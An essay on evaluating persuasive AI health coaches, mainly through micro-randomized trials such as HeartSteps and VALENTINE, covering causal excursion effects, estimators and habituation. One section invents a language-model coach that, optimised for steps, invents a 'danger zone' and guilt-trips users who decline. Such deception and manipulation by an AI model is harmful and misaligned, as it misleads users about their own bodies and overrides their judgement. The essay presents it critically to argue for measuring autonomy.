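# Evaluating persuasive AI coaches: effectiveness, habituation and respect for autonomy

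## What an AI coach does and what an evaluation must find out

An AI coach is software that uses AI to choose or write messages meant to change what a user does, such as walking more, drinking less or taking a medicine on time. Most research on such software comes from health, and a phone app that encourages walking is a typical case. A woman who works at a desk and wants to move more might install the app and choose to get its messages at lunchtime. At 12.30 each weekday, her phone buzzes with a suggestion to go out for ten minutes, and sometimes she goes. This example is useful because steps are easy to count and hardly anyone objects to the goal, so any objection has to be about how the app pursues it.

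The message at 12.30 is a prompt, which here means a message the system sends unasked. The same app might also have a map of pleasant routes that she can open whenever she likes. Health researchers call prompts "push" help and resources like the map "pull" help. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials*, point out that pull help relies on people to notice that they need it and to be motivated enough to ask, as when a smoker looks up coping strategies during a craving. Someone who has forgotten her walking plan by Wednesday will not open a route map. The reason to send a prompt is that it can reach her anyway. But the system then chooses the moment and the subject, which she would have chosen herself if she had asked for help. The prompt can arrive during a meeting, or on a day when she has good reason to stay in, and its wording can make it hard to refuse.

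### From fixed reminders to conversation

The simplest coach sends its message at a fixed time. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a 2025 review, recommends this, or a random choice among several reasonable times, mainly for new users, about whom the system knows nothing yet. Once the system has some information about a user, it can choose better times.

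A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a program that adjusts its help to the person's changing situation. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) says the chances to adjust can come anywhere from weekly to many times a day. Each moment when the system may send a prompt or stay silent is a decision point, and an explicit rule determines which it does. For example, the walking app might check at 12.30, 15.30 and 17.30, and suggest a walk if she has been sitting for the last 40 minutes, she is not driving, her calendar is free and it is not raining. Otherwise it would send nothing.

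Such a rule has to track both whether the moment offers an opportunity (or a danger, such as a craving) and whether the person is receptive, meaning willing to take in help just then. She has an opportunity to walk after 40 minutes in a chair, but she may be an hour from a deadline and not want to hear about it. Klasnja and colleagues observe that theories of behaviour are rarely detailed enough to determine when a message should go out, so the 40-minute threshold in the rule above is a guess until somebody tests it.

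A designer has usually written every sentence of this type of coach in advance. A large language model can instead write each message as needed and respond to the user's replies. Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026) describes one such system, Bloom. Its conversational agent interviews new users about their goals and past attempts, proposes a weekly exercise plan and, with their permission, adds it to their calendar. It then checks in by chat and changes the plan when it rains or they feel unwell. In the opening interview, one AI agent picks one of 11 conversational strategies, such as asking an open question, and a second agent writes the reply in that style. The researchers added this two-step process because a model with simpler instructions drifted off topic and gave unsolicited advice.

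A reviewer can read every message in a fixed library before the trial begins, but there is no complete list of a language model's possible messages. Two users in the same trial may also receive quite different arguments, and the persuasion can continue over several turns of conversation.

General consumer products now include software that acts without being prompted. OpenAI announced personal agents called Dots in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot keeps working when its user is not chatting with it and can suggest or complete next steps. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can read emails and calendar events. These agents are assistants, not coaches, but they already have what an adaptive coach needs, including far more information about the user's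 day than a walking app gets from a motion sensor. A Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions, but a suggestion to take a walk would probably not count as sensitive.

### What there is to measure

The proximal outcome is what researchers measure soon after a decision point. For the lunchtime prompt, it could be the number of steps in the following 30 minutes. The distal outcome is the lasting result the coach is meant to produce, such as lower blood pressure after six months or, in the walking app HeartSteps that Klasnja and colleagues use as their example, 150 minutes of moderate activity every week. The usual hope is that many small proximal gains add up to the distal one. Klasnja and colleagues say only that they "presumably" do. This caution is justified, since a woman who walks at 12.30 because her phone buzzed may skip the walk she would have taken after dinner.

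Engagement is harder to define. *Engagement of Users in Digital Health Applications* (Aktas, Cambon and Aromatario, 2026) reviewed 52 articles and found four ways of understanding it: as usage, as the user's experience, as a mixture of the two, and as progress towards the health goal itself. The mixed version is the most practical here. *Engagement With a Web-Based Intervention to Reduce Harmful Drinking* takes a definition of this kind from earlier work by Perski and colleagues, in which engagement covers how much, how often and how deeply people use a program, and the attention, interest and feeling they bring to it. By this definition, someone who swipes the walking prompt away each day without reading it shows some use but no attention or interest.

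Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that recovers after a rest or a change of stimulus. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* quotes a standard list of its features, which includes at least partial recovery once the stimulus has been withheld for a time. Suppose a woman's phone buzzes to prompt a lunchtime walk, and by week five she has stopped responding. If she takes a two-week holiday without her phone and starts walking again at the buzz when she returns, that looks like habituation. If she had stopped because a new job left her no lunch break, the two weeks without prompts would not bring the walks back.

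An override is a deliberate act by which the user refuses, postpones, mutes or switches off prompts, such as tapping "not today" when the coach suggests a walk. If the user doesn't react to the prompt at all, that is a non-response rather than an override, because she may have decided against the walk or never seen the message.

Autonomy means that the user's own judgement governs what she does. In the walking case, she decides whether a walk is worth taking today, for reasons she would recognise as hers, and the app's message informs that decision without replacing it. Descriptions of coaches often mention autonomy. Emma Brunskill, one of the senior researchers behind Bloom, says the app "privileges human autonomy", and its team chose a non-prescriptive style after interviewing health experts. This describes the app's design, but a study would have to find out whether users of a given coach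 keep their own judgement. It could start by asking whether they endorse the coach's influence, meaning that they judge it, on reflection, to have been welcome.

### Three questions

An evaluation of an AI coach should establish whether the coach works, whether it keeps working, and whether it respects the user's own judgement. Much of the literature is still at an earlier stage. Of the 62 adaptive interventions that *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* reviewed in 2024, 71% had studies that aimed to assess feasibility, acceptability or usability. These are sensible checks before paying for a large trial. But people can find a walking app acceptable and easy to use without walking any further, and they can like an influence that they would reject if they knew how it worked.

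An invented example shows how a coach can be effective without respecting its users' autonomy. Suppose a company gives a language-model walking coach to 600 office workers, and each weekday at 12.30 the coach either sends a message or doesn't, at random. In the first month, users take an average of 900 steps in the half hour after a message and 600 when no message is sent. The coach is still effective in the sixth month, when the difference is 250 steps and users' blood pressure has fallen further than in a comparison group without the app.

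Suppose somebody then reads the messages. The company had set the system to favour whatever wording produced the most steps, and it now sends lines such as "Your sitting pattern this week has moved you into the danger zone." There is no danger zone, and the system has calculated nothing. When a user taps "not today", the next day's message mentions how disappointed her family would be to see her give up. The company then shows users how the system came to use these lines, and most say they would never have agreed to that process.

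Honest reminders that worked equally well would have produced the same step counts. The health benefit is also real, and someone could argue that frightening the user was good for her if it lowered her blood pressure. But she signed up for reminders, and she walked because of a false belief about her own body. Because the danger was made up, she could not weigh it properly. Definitions of manipulation differ, but any useful evaluation would have to distinguish this coach from an honest one, which is impossible if it records only steps and blood pressure.

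A coach may also be honest, considerate and useless. Bloom had mixed results. Stanford HAI reports that in a four-week study, Bloom's users shifted their beliefs about exercise, but their activity increased by about as much as that of people who had the same app without the language model. Whether that is a success depends on which outcome the coach was meant to change, and it is better to decide that before the trial.

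### Why before-and-after figures and usage counts fall short

The simplest evaluation compares users' behaviour before and after they start using the app, but it cannot show how much of any change the app caused. If users averaged 5,000 steps a day in March and 6,500 in May, longer days may explain part of the increase. People also tend to install a walking app when they have just resolved to walk more, and some of them would have walked more without the app. The UK government's guidance page *Before-and-after study* (2020) gives the parallel case of an app for depression: some people recover over time without treatment, so an improvement among users does not show what effect the app had. The guidance adds that a finding of no change is hard to interpret. For example, a coach that kept people at 5,000 steps from September to December may have prevented a winter decline.

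This problem does occur in physical activity trials. *Control group improvements in physical activity intervention trials* examined 29 trials and found that in eight of them (28%), the control group also became meaningfully more active without receiving the intervention under test. The threshold was fairly high: at least 60 extra minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity a week, or a 10% rise in the share of participants who met the recommended level. Measurement may be part of the reason, since people sometimes change their activity when they know it is being recorded. In any of those eight trials, someone who compared only the control group's activity before and after would have credited the improvement to an intervention the group never received.

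Companies collect usage figures automatically, but a correlation between opening the coach every day and walking a lot does not show that the coach causes the walking. *A self-report measure of engagement with digital behavior change interventions (DBCIs)* gives two other explanations. People who are already succeeding may use the app more, perhaps because they like seeing a rising graph, and heavy users may have differed from light users from the start. Either would produce the same correlation even if the coach had no effect.

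It is not clear that more use is better. Aktas and colleagues cite studies in which infrequent use was just as effective as frequent use, and others in which longer sessions indicated that the app was awkward to use. They also describe a distinction between engagement with the technology and engagement with the change in behaviour, so a person may stop using an app but keep up the new behaviour. If the woman at the desk has made her lunchtime walk a habit and deletes the app in month three, the coach has succeeded, but the company's usage data will show a lost customer. The coach with the invented danger zone might have excellent usage figures because frightened people check their phones more often.

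### What one randomization per person leaves open

The standard remedy for these problems is the randomized controlled trial. For example, researchers randomly assign 300 people to use the app and 300 to go without it, then compare the groups' blood pressure six months later. Because the assignment is random, the season and the participants' motivation should affect both groups about equally, so a difference in blood pressure is good evidence that the app caused it. No other method is better for testing whether a whole package works on average.

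Suppose the app group ends up walking 800 more steps a day than the comparison group. The trial does not show whether the lunchtime prompt or the weekly progress chart caused the difference, or whether the 12.30 prompt helped while the 17.30 one only irritated people. Weekly step counts could show the whole app's advantage shrinking over time, but not whether this happened because the prompts became less effective or because people stopped looking at the chart.

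Comparing the half hours after a prompt with the half hours after silence within the app group can mislead, because the app sends prompts by a rule. If it sends them only when the user is free and the weather is dry, she will walk more after prompts than after silences even if every message is blank. Klasnja and colleagues stress that randomization at the start of a trial doesn't protect against this kind of error, because it determines only who gets the app, not when the app sends prompts. A factorial trial, which assigns people at random to different combinations of components, can separate the effect of the prompt from that of the chart, but it cannot show when a prompt helps most.

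A micro-randomized trial randomizes each participant again at every decision point. For example, in the protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, the system randomly picks one of three kinds of reminder at each scheduled mealtime, and the researchers check whether the participant records the meal within two hours. Because each person can receive all three kinds many times, the trial can compare them within the same person and show whether a reminder that worked in the first week still works later.

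Even with repeated randomization, researchers must choose which outcomes to record. If they record only step counts, the message about the danger zone will rank best in the trial. To learn whether the coach respects its users' judgement, they must also record when users override it, explain to users how the messages work, and then ask whether they endorse them.

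## How a micro-randomized trial measures the effect of one prompt

HeartSteps was a six-week trial of a walking app for sedentary adults, and much of the literature on micro-randomized trials uses it as the worked example. Participants wore a wristband that counted their steps minute by minute. Each chose five times of day when the app might send a suggestion, roughly the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. This gave each person 210 decision points over 42 days.

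At each decision point, the app randomly chose one of three options. It sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, an "anti-sedentary" suggestion, such as stretching one's arms, with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. The walking suggestions took two to five minutes to carry out, and the anti-sedentary ones took a minute or two. Each suggestion was worded to fit the weather, the time and the person's location. It appeared on the phone's lock screen and disappeared after 30 minutes if the person didn't touch it. The researchers counted steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point, even when the app sent nothing, so that they could compare steps with and without a suggestion.

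*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* gives the reasons for these numbers, most of which were compromises. The team first planned a decision point for every minute of the waking day. But earlier data on employed people showed that a person's step count varied most around the five times listed above, so there seemed to be more room to change it at those times.

The team set the probability of sending a suggestion at 0.6 after pilot testing. They had originally planned on 0.4, or two suggestions a day, which they thought people could take without feeling burdened or starting to ignore them (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015, *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth*). But in the pilot, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket. The team raised the probability to 0.6, expecting to send three suggestions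 a day and have people see two.

The 30-minute window was also a judgement. Five or even 15 minutes might not give someone time to put her shoes on and go. An hour, as planned in 2015, would include so much unrelated walking that it could hide the effect of a one-minute stretch. But with a 30-minute window, someone who reads the suggestion at 12.30 and walks at 13.10 looks the same as someone who ignored it.

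### Moments when the app must stay silent

Before making its random choice, the app checked whether a suggestion would be safe and sensible. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors indicated that the participant might be driving, since a notification could distract her and cause an accident. It also sent nothing if she had switched suggestions off for a few hours, had finished a bout of activity in the last 90 seconds, or was already walking, when a suggestion to walk would seem foolish.

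Researchers call a participant "unavailable" when sending a prompt would be unethical or senseless, or when the participant has refused it, and they leave such moments out of the analysis. Liao and colleagues argue that the effect of a prompt is of no interest then. The trial therefore provides no evidence about those moments. The HeartSteps sensors could not distinguish a driver from a bus passenger, so both counted as unavailable, and the trial can't show whether suggestions work on buses. A coach built on its results should also send no suggestions on buses, at least until somebody tests them there.

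Availability rules can also cause problems. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) describes later HeartSteps trials in which a participant was unavailable if she had taken more than 2,000 steps in the previous two hours, or if no data from her watch had reached the server for 40 minutes. A data storage problem made one of these criteria depend on the algorithm that chose the prompts, so the algorithm partly determined which moments entered its own evaluation.

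### The causal excursion effect

For a participant at 12.30 on day 9, the effect of a suggestion is the difference between the steps she would take in the next half hour with it and without it. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the trial can't measure the effect on her at that moment, but randomization lets it estimate an average effect. Across many decision points, the moments with a suggestion resemble those without one, on average, in workload, mood and other unmeasured factors, so the difference in average steps between them estimates the average effect of a suggestion.

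The quantity that researchers estimate this way is the causal excursion effect:

$$\beta(t,s)=E\left[\,Y_{t+1}(\text{past},\,1)-Y_{t+1}(\text{past},\,0)\;\middle|\;I_t=1,\;S_t=s\,\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings in HeartSteps:

- $t$ is the number of the decision point, from 1 to 210.
- $Y_{t+1}$ is the proximal outcome, the step count in the 30 minutes after decision point $t$.
- "Past" is the whole record of what the app sent and didn't send before $t$. It can also affect whether the person is available at $t$ and what situation she is in.
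- The 1 and the 0 inside the brackets stand for sending a suggestion at $t$ and sending nothing at $t$.
- $I_t=1$ means that the person is available.
- $S_t=s$ picks out a situation of interest, such as being at home. Researchers who want the overall effect leave it out.
- $E$ is the average over people and over the random histories that the trial gave them.

Read aloud, the formula goes like this: among people who are available at decision point $t$ and in situation $s$, and who have received whatever the trial's schedule happened to send them so far, the effect is the average difference between the steps they would take in the next half hour with a suggestion now and the steps they would take without one. (Researchers can extend the definition to outcomes measured days later.)

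To get a single figure for the whole trial, the researchers average $\beta(t)$ over all 210 decision points, weighting each by the share of participants available at it. If 90% are available at lunch and 45% during the evening commute, lunch counts twice as much as the commute.

### The effect belongs to a schedule

An "excursion" is a brief departure from a schedule. Up to $t$, the person has received suggestions under the trial's rules, which in HeartSteps meant about three a day when she was available. The formula compares two departures from those rules, one that certainly sends a suggestion at $t$ and one that certainly doesn't.

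The same prompt can have two different effects, both correctly measured, when it is sent on different schedules. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* compares a schedule of one prompt every other day with a schedule of four a day. Someone on the sparse schedule may still be curious when her phone buzzes, while someone on the dense one may have stopped caring, and the next prompt might then do almost nothing for her. For practical purposes, the prompt is a different treatment on each schedule. A good result at three prompts a day is therefore not evidence of what eight a day would do.

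Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, add that the effect indicates whether sending a prompt more or less often in a given situation would improve on the policy the trial used, not how prompting at every opportunity compares with never prompting. This helps a developer improve an app step by step, but it is less useful for choosing between two finished policies.

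To compare whole policies, researchers randomize people once, at the start. BariFit, a 120-day trial of a weight-maintenance program for people who had undergone bariatric surgery, used both this method and micro-randomization. To test whether a daily step goal works better over four months with a rest day about once a week, researchers randomly assigned each participant to one arrangement for the whole trial. They also randomized, five times a day, whether each participant received a walking suggestion.

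### Estimating the effect, step by step

The standard method is the weighted and centered least-squares estimator, which Boruvka and colleagues introduced in 2018. It resembles an ordinary regression adapted to this kind of trial.

The analyst starts with a working model that roughly predicts the step count after each decision point from what was known beforehand. In HeartSteps, the obvious predictor is the step count in the previous half hour, since people who have just been moving tend to keep moving. The model can be crude because it only needs to remove some of the noise.

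The analyst next centres the treatment variable by coding a suggestion as 1 and silence as 0, then subtracting 0.6, the probability of a suggestion. A suggestion becomes +0.4 and a silence −0.6, and these values average zero over many randomizations. The analyst then weights each moment by the availability indicator $I_t$, which is 1 for available moments and 0 for unavailable ones, so unavailable moments drop out.

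Finally, the computer looks for the values of $\alpha$ (the working model's coefficients) and $\beta$ (the effect) that make this sum as small as possible, over all people $i$ and decision points $t$:

$$\sum_i\sum_t I_{it}\left[\,Y_{i,t+1}-Z_{it}^{T}\alpha-(A_{it}-0.6)\,\beta\,\right]^2$$

Here $Z_{it}^{T}\alpha$ is the working model's prediction, and $A_{it}$ is 1 for a suggestion and 0 for no suggestion. In this form $\beta$ is the average effect over the trial. To find out whether the effect differs between, say, home and elsewhere, the analyst lets $\beta$ depend on location.

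An invented example with one participant and six decision points is small enough to work by hand.

| Decision point | Suggestion | Steps in half hour before | Steps in half hour after | Predicted steps | Above or below prediction | Centred treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, morning commute | none (driving) | 20 | 600 | – | – | – |
| Monday, lunch | sent | 100 | 180 | 170 | +10 | +0.4 |
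| Monday, mid-afternoon | none | 200 | 170 | 220 | −50 | −0.6 |
| Monday, evening commute | sent | 300 | 300 | 270 | +30 | +0.4 |
| Monday, after dinner | none | 100 | 160 | 170 | −10 | −0.6 |
| Tuesday, morning commute | sent | 200 | 240 | 220 | +20 | +0.4 |

The first row has weight 0 because she was driving. She then parked and walked 600 steps to her office, and those steps are not evidence about the effect of suggestions. If the analyst counted this row as an ordinary case of no suggestion, the average would be 310 steps without a suggestion and 240 with one, and suggestions would seem to make her walk less.

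For the other five rows, least squares gives a working model of 120 steps plus half the steps in the previous half hour. After lunch, for instance, the prediction is 120 + 50 = 170 steps, and she took 180, 10 more than predicted. Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the results gives 4 + 30 + 12 + 6 + 8 = 60. The squared centred treatments add up to 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.2. Dividing the first sum by the second gives an estimated effect of 60 ÷ 1.2 = 50 extra steps per suggestion.

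Simply comparing the averages would have given a difference of 240 − 165 = 75 steps. By chance, she had already been more active before the suggestions, averaging 200 steps in the preceding half hour, compared with 150 before the times without a suggestion. Under the working model, this earlier difference accounts for 25 of the 75 steps.

Such luck matters a lot in a table this small. Over thousands of randomizations it evens out, and the plain and adjusted comparisons would converge on the same answer. A poor working model therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This property is useful because by the last week of HeartSteps each participant had a history of hundreds of variables, and nobody could write down a correct model of how they all affect the next half hour.

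With a constant probability like 0.6, the centring doesn't change the estimate. It matters when the app varies the probability, for example by sending prompts more often to people who have been sitting for a long time. In that case the analyst also weights each decision point according to how likely the app was to do what it did there. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (Seewald, Smith and colleagues, 2018) therefore advises researchers to store the randomization probability at every decision point, along with the result and the time. Without the stored probability, the analyst may be unable to do the centring.

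The estimate can be taken at face value only if the model of the effect itself is correct. Suppose the analyst assumes that the effect changes in a straight line over the six weeks, when it actually drops quickly and then levels off. The estimate is then the straight line that best approximates the true curve, as *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) explains. That line can still be a useful summary, but it may be well off on any particular day.

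### Why ordinary multilevel models can mislead

Researchers who measure the same people repeatedly usually analyze the data with a multilevel model. It gives each person a separate baseline and uses the correlation among that person's measurements to make the estimates more precise. In a micro-randomized trial, this model can produce a wrong answer if it includes the kind of background variable that analysts most want to include.

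Statisticians call a variable endogenous if earlier outcomes or treatments can affect it. In a trial of a walking app, the step count in the half hour before a decision point is endogenous. It depends on how active the person generally is, and it may depend on the suggestion she got two hours earlier. The weather is not endogenous, because neither her earlier walking nor the app's suggestions can affect it.

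*Linear mixed models with endogenous covariates* (Qian, Klasnja and Murphy, 2019) shows the difficulty in a case with no treatment, only two successive outcomes, where the first is used to predict the second. Suppose that an unusually active half hour for a given person doesn't predict their activity in the next, and that half of the variation in step counts comes from lasting differences between people. Across the whole group, 100 extra steps in the first half hour will still predict 50 extra in the second, because active people take more steps in both. The multilevel model's coefficient describes the relationship within a person, which is zero, so an analyst would be wrong to interpret it as the relationship across the group. With background variables like the weather, the two relationships would be the same.

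The estimate of the treatment effect can be biased in a related way. Because a multilevel model analyzes a person's measurements jointly, its calculation combines the lunchtime suggestion with the mid-afternoon outcome. But the lunchtime suggestion may have changed her step count before the mid-afternoon decision point, or whether she was available then. The cross-terms that should average out to zero may therefore not do so. Qian and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this bias can arise even when the randomization probability is constant.

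The weighted and centered estimator avoids the problem by treating the decision points as if they were separate when it estimates the effect. It accounts for the correlation among one person's measurements only in the standard error, with a further correction when the trial has fewer than about 50 people.

Qian and colleagues show that the coefficients of multilevel models can still describe effects for particular people if the background variable depends on a person's hidden traits only through what the researchers have already recorded. This condition holds when the variable is the previous outcome, but it is less plausible for a variable like mood, which may reflect a great deal that no sensor picked up.

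### What HeartSteps found

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that sending a suggestion raised the step count in the next half hour by 14% (35 steps on a base of 253, p = .06), averaged over all days and both kinds of suggestion. The analysis covers the 37 of 44 enrolled adults who completed the trial.

The analysts used the logarithm of the step count because a few very long walks would otherwise dominate the average. The estimate on the log scale is 0.131, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.268. Converted back, this is a gain of about 14%, with an interval from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 31%. The 35 steps also seem to come from this conversion, since 14% of 253 is 35. The best guess is a modest benefit, but by the usual standard the trial narrowly failed to rule out no benefit.

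Thirty-five steps take about 20 seconds to walk. A suggestion is unlikely to prompt a walk that short, so the average probably combines some suggestions that led to a proper walk with many that people ignored and others that they never saw. Seewald and colleagues report that the app recorded whether a participant rated a suggestion but could not detect whether she had read it without rating it. The 14% is therefore the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not it was seen. If a third went unseen, as the pilot implied, and had no effect, the effect of a seen suggestion would be about 50% larger.

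The average also combines two kinds of message that had different effects. Walking suggestions raised the step count by 24%, or 59 steps (p = .02), while anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect. People may still have followed the anti-sedentary suggestions, since stretching at a desk does what the app suggested but adds no steps. The effect of a suggestion was also much larger at the start of the study than at the end.

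*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* also reports an analysis by location. Walking suggestions seemed to work better at home or at work, with an estimated increase of roughly 53%, than elsewhere, where the estimate was about 5%. The p-value for the difference is .049, and this was one of several secondary questions, so different results in a few half hours could have changed the conclusion. A designer might reasonably test a rule that sends suggestions only at home and at work, but shouldn't adopt it on this evidence alone.

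### Why 37 people can be enough

The HeartSteps team planned to detect an effect of 0.1 of the outcome's standard deviation, half the size that behavioural scientists call small. Liao and colleagues calculated that this required 32 participants, and the trial had 37. By the standard formula, a trial that randomized and measured each person only once would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

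Most of the reduction in the number of participants needed comes from comparing each person with herself. The 37 participants had 7,770 possible decision points between them, and each participant's half hours with a suggestion are compared with her half hours without one. The rest of the reduction comes from assuming that the effect changes smoothly over time. Testing decision point 83 on its own, without data from nearby points, would again require thousands of participants.

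The required sample size depends most on the size of the effect. In Liao and colleagues' calculations, halving the effect from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the requirement from 32 people to 112. If people are available at 40% of decision points instead of 70%, the requirement rises from 32 to 52. The randomization probability $p$ enters the formula as $p(1-p)$, which is largest when a prompt is as likely as no prompt. Its value is 0.24 whether $p$ is 0.4 or 0.6, so the extra daily suggestion that HeartSteps introduced after the pilot did not change the required sample size, though it did increase the burden on participants.

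A planner must also guess the shape of the effect over time. The calculation for HeartSteps assumed that the effect would be zero on the first day and peak around day 29 as participants learned to use the suggestions, but nearly the opposite happened. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, power stayed close to 80% under several wrong assumptions about shape, as long as a smooth curve could roughly approximate the true effect over time. Overestimating the size of the effect or people's availability reduced power more.

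Testing different parts of one app can require different numbers of people. HeartSteps also randomized an evening prompt to plan the next day's activity, but this had only one decision point a day, or 1,554 in total, and the team treated it as a secondary question. All the decision points, however many there are, come from the same 37 people, so 200 half hours of data from an office worker are good evidence of how she responds to prompts but weak evidence of how a retired bus driver would.

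### Yes-or-no outcomes and several kinds of message

Many coaches aim at something that either happens or doesn't. In Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, researchers wanted to know whether a notification got people to open the app. The difference in average step counts then gives way to a ratio of probabilities. In their 2026 paper, Lin and Qian define the effect of message type $k$ as

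$$\log\frac{\text{probability of the outcome after message } k}{\text{probability of the outcome after silence}}$$

with the same conditions as before: the person is available, and her history follows the trial's schedule. Suppose that people open an app in the hour after 10% of silences, 12% of plain reminders and 15% of messages that ask a question. The ratios are 1.2 and 1.5, and their logarithms are about 0.18 and 0.41. The difference between the logarithms, 0.22, means that the question works 1.25 times as well as the reminder. A positive number favours the message, and zero means that it makes no difference.

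Their estimator uses the same techniques as the one for step counts. Each message type gets its own centered indicator, and the working model for the outcome when no message is sent can be wrong without biasing the result. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (Lin and Qian, 2025) had already extended the weighted and centered method to several message types for outcomes like step counts. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) follows that extension in its analysis of an interactive AI tool.

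The ratio of two probabilities has an upper limit. If 60% of people would open the app without a message, no message can double that share. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2025) offers estimators based on odds instead (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Odds ratios have no such limit, but most readers find them harder to interpret.

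Testing more types of message requires more participants. MiWaves, a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use, had seven options, which were silence and six message types that differed in length and in the response they called for. When more types share the same number of prompts, each is judged on fewer half hours, and the difference between two decent messages is usually smaller than the difference between a message and nothing. Lin and Qian's 2026 formula gives the number of people needed to compare message types. They recommend planning pessimistically, by assuming a constant effect unless there is strong reason to expect another shape, and by taking the low end of the plausible range for the effect, for availability and for how often the outcome happens without a prompt. In their simulations, wrong planning assumptions did not produce extra false positives, but some left the trial too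 small to detect a real effect.

### What the method takes for granted

The trial has to randomize with known probabilities, and every option must have a chance above zero whenever someone is available. The design guarantees this if the software works. When the probability is constant, a simple check is to compare how often people were at home when the app sent a suggestion and when it didn't. A large gap would suggest a fault.

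The analysis assumes that one person's prompts do not affect another person's outcome. This is reasonable for an app that people use alone. It fails if a woman gets a suggestion to walk and takes along a colleague who got none. The colleague's steps then count as steps without a suggestion, and the effect looks smaller than it is. Apps with team contests or shared goals have this problem by design.

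The most important assumption for an AI coach is about what counts as the treatment. In HeartSteps, "a suggestion" covered walking and anti-sedentary messages in many wordings, and the average effect treats them as one compound treatment. The HeartSteps team could separate the effects of the two kinds of message because the app had randomized between them. The team could not do this afterwards for features of the wording, such as a mention of the weather, that the app had chosen by some other rule.

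A language model may never send the same message twice. The trial can still estimate the average effect of a message from the system, but that average applies to the mix of messages the system happened to write. If the developer updates the model in week four, the mix changes, and so does the treatment. A trial of the invented coach with its "danger zone" would combine honest reminders and false alarms into a single estimate, so we couldn't tell which of them got people walking.

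## Why the effect of a prompt fades

HeartSteps suggestions worked much better at the start of the six-week trial than at the end. On the log scale, *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* gives the effect of a suggestion on day $d$ as $0.507-0.018d$, counting the first day as day 0. Raising $e$ to that power and subtracting 1 gives the proportional change in steps over the next half hour.

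| Day | Effect on the log scale | Steps compared with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.507 | 66% more |
| 20 | 0.147 | 16% more |
| 28 | 0.003 | about the same |
| 41 | −0.231 | 21% fewer |

The evidence that the effect declines is strong. The 95% confidence interval for the daily change runs from −0.031 to −0.006, which excludes zero. The effect on day 0 is much less certain, with an interval from 22% to 126% more steps.

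Taken literally, the last row means that people walked a fifth less after a suggestion to walk than after no suggestion. This is more likely to be a result of fitting a straight line than of irritated users refusing to walk out of defiance. A line that slopes downwards eventually crosses zero, whatever the real effect does. For example, an effect that halves every ten days never turns negative, but the best straight line through six weeks of it drops below zero at about day 37.

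The line is also least certain at its ends. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an interval for day 41 from about 40% fewer steps to 5% more, so there may have been no effect by then. The analysts also fitted a flexible curve, which stayed close to the line, so the line is a fair summary of these six weeks. Extending it further is unreliable, because by day 90 the formula would give 67% fewer steps after a suggestion.

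### The decline in other trials

VALENTINE lasted much longer than HeartSteps and prompted people less often. *Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* (Golbus, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports on 108 people who were starting cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised lifestyle program for heart patients. At four times of day chosen by each patient, the system randomly either sent their smartwatch a text encouraging light activity or sent nothing. The researchers then counted the patient's steps over the next 60 minutes. There were 70,552 randomizations over six months.

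| Period | Fitbit users | Apple Watch users (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 17% more steps (7% to 28%) | 10% more (−1% to 20%) |
| Days 31–120 | no effect | 1% more (−4% to 5%) |
| Days 121–182 | no effect | 6% more (0% to 11%) |

The differences between the columns are hard to interpret. Patients got the watch that worked with their own phone, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the watches measure activity differently. The 6% in the last period could be a real recovery, but its interval overlaps the one for the middle period, and chance could explain the difference. Habituation alone would not explain a recovery while the texts kept coming, but patients who had finished their rehabilitation sessions may have had more time for a short walk.

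In both trials, most of the effect had gone after about a month, though the number of messages was very different. VALENTINE sent an average of 0.9 texts a day, or about 27 in the first 30 days. HeartSteps aimed for three suggestions a day, or about 84 by the time its estimated effect reaches zero. This suggests that time matters as well as the number of prompts, but the evidence is weak because the trials also differed in their participants and outcomes.

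One possible remedy is to make the messages more personal. In the VALENTINE trial, about half of the 284 texts included the patient's preferred name. Atluri (2026), in *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, found that these texts did no better than the others. Over the whole trial, the ratio of their effects was 0.99 for both kinds of watch, and the intervals allow for an advantage of at most 6%. In the first month, when the texts worked best, those with names did slightly worse, although this could be chance.

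The time of day, the day of the week and the choice between walking and stretching made no consistent difference either. Men responded more than women in some analyses, but not in the same period for both watches. The effect of matching texts to the weather remains untested, because the system always sent indoor suggestions when rain or snow was expected and so left no unmatched texts for comparison.

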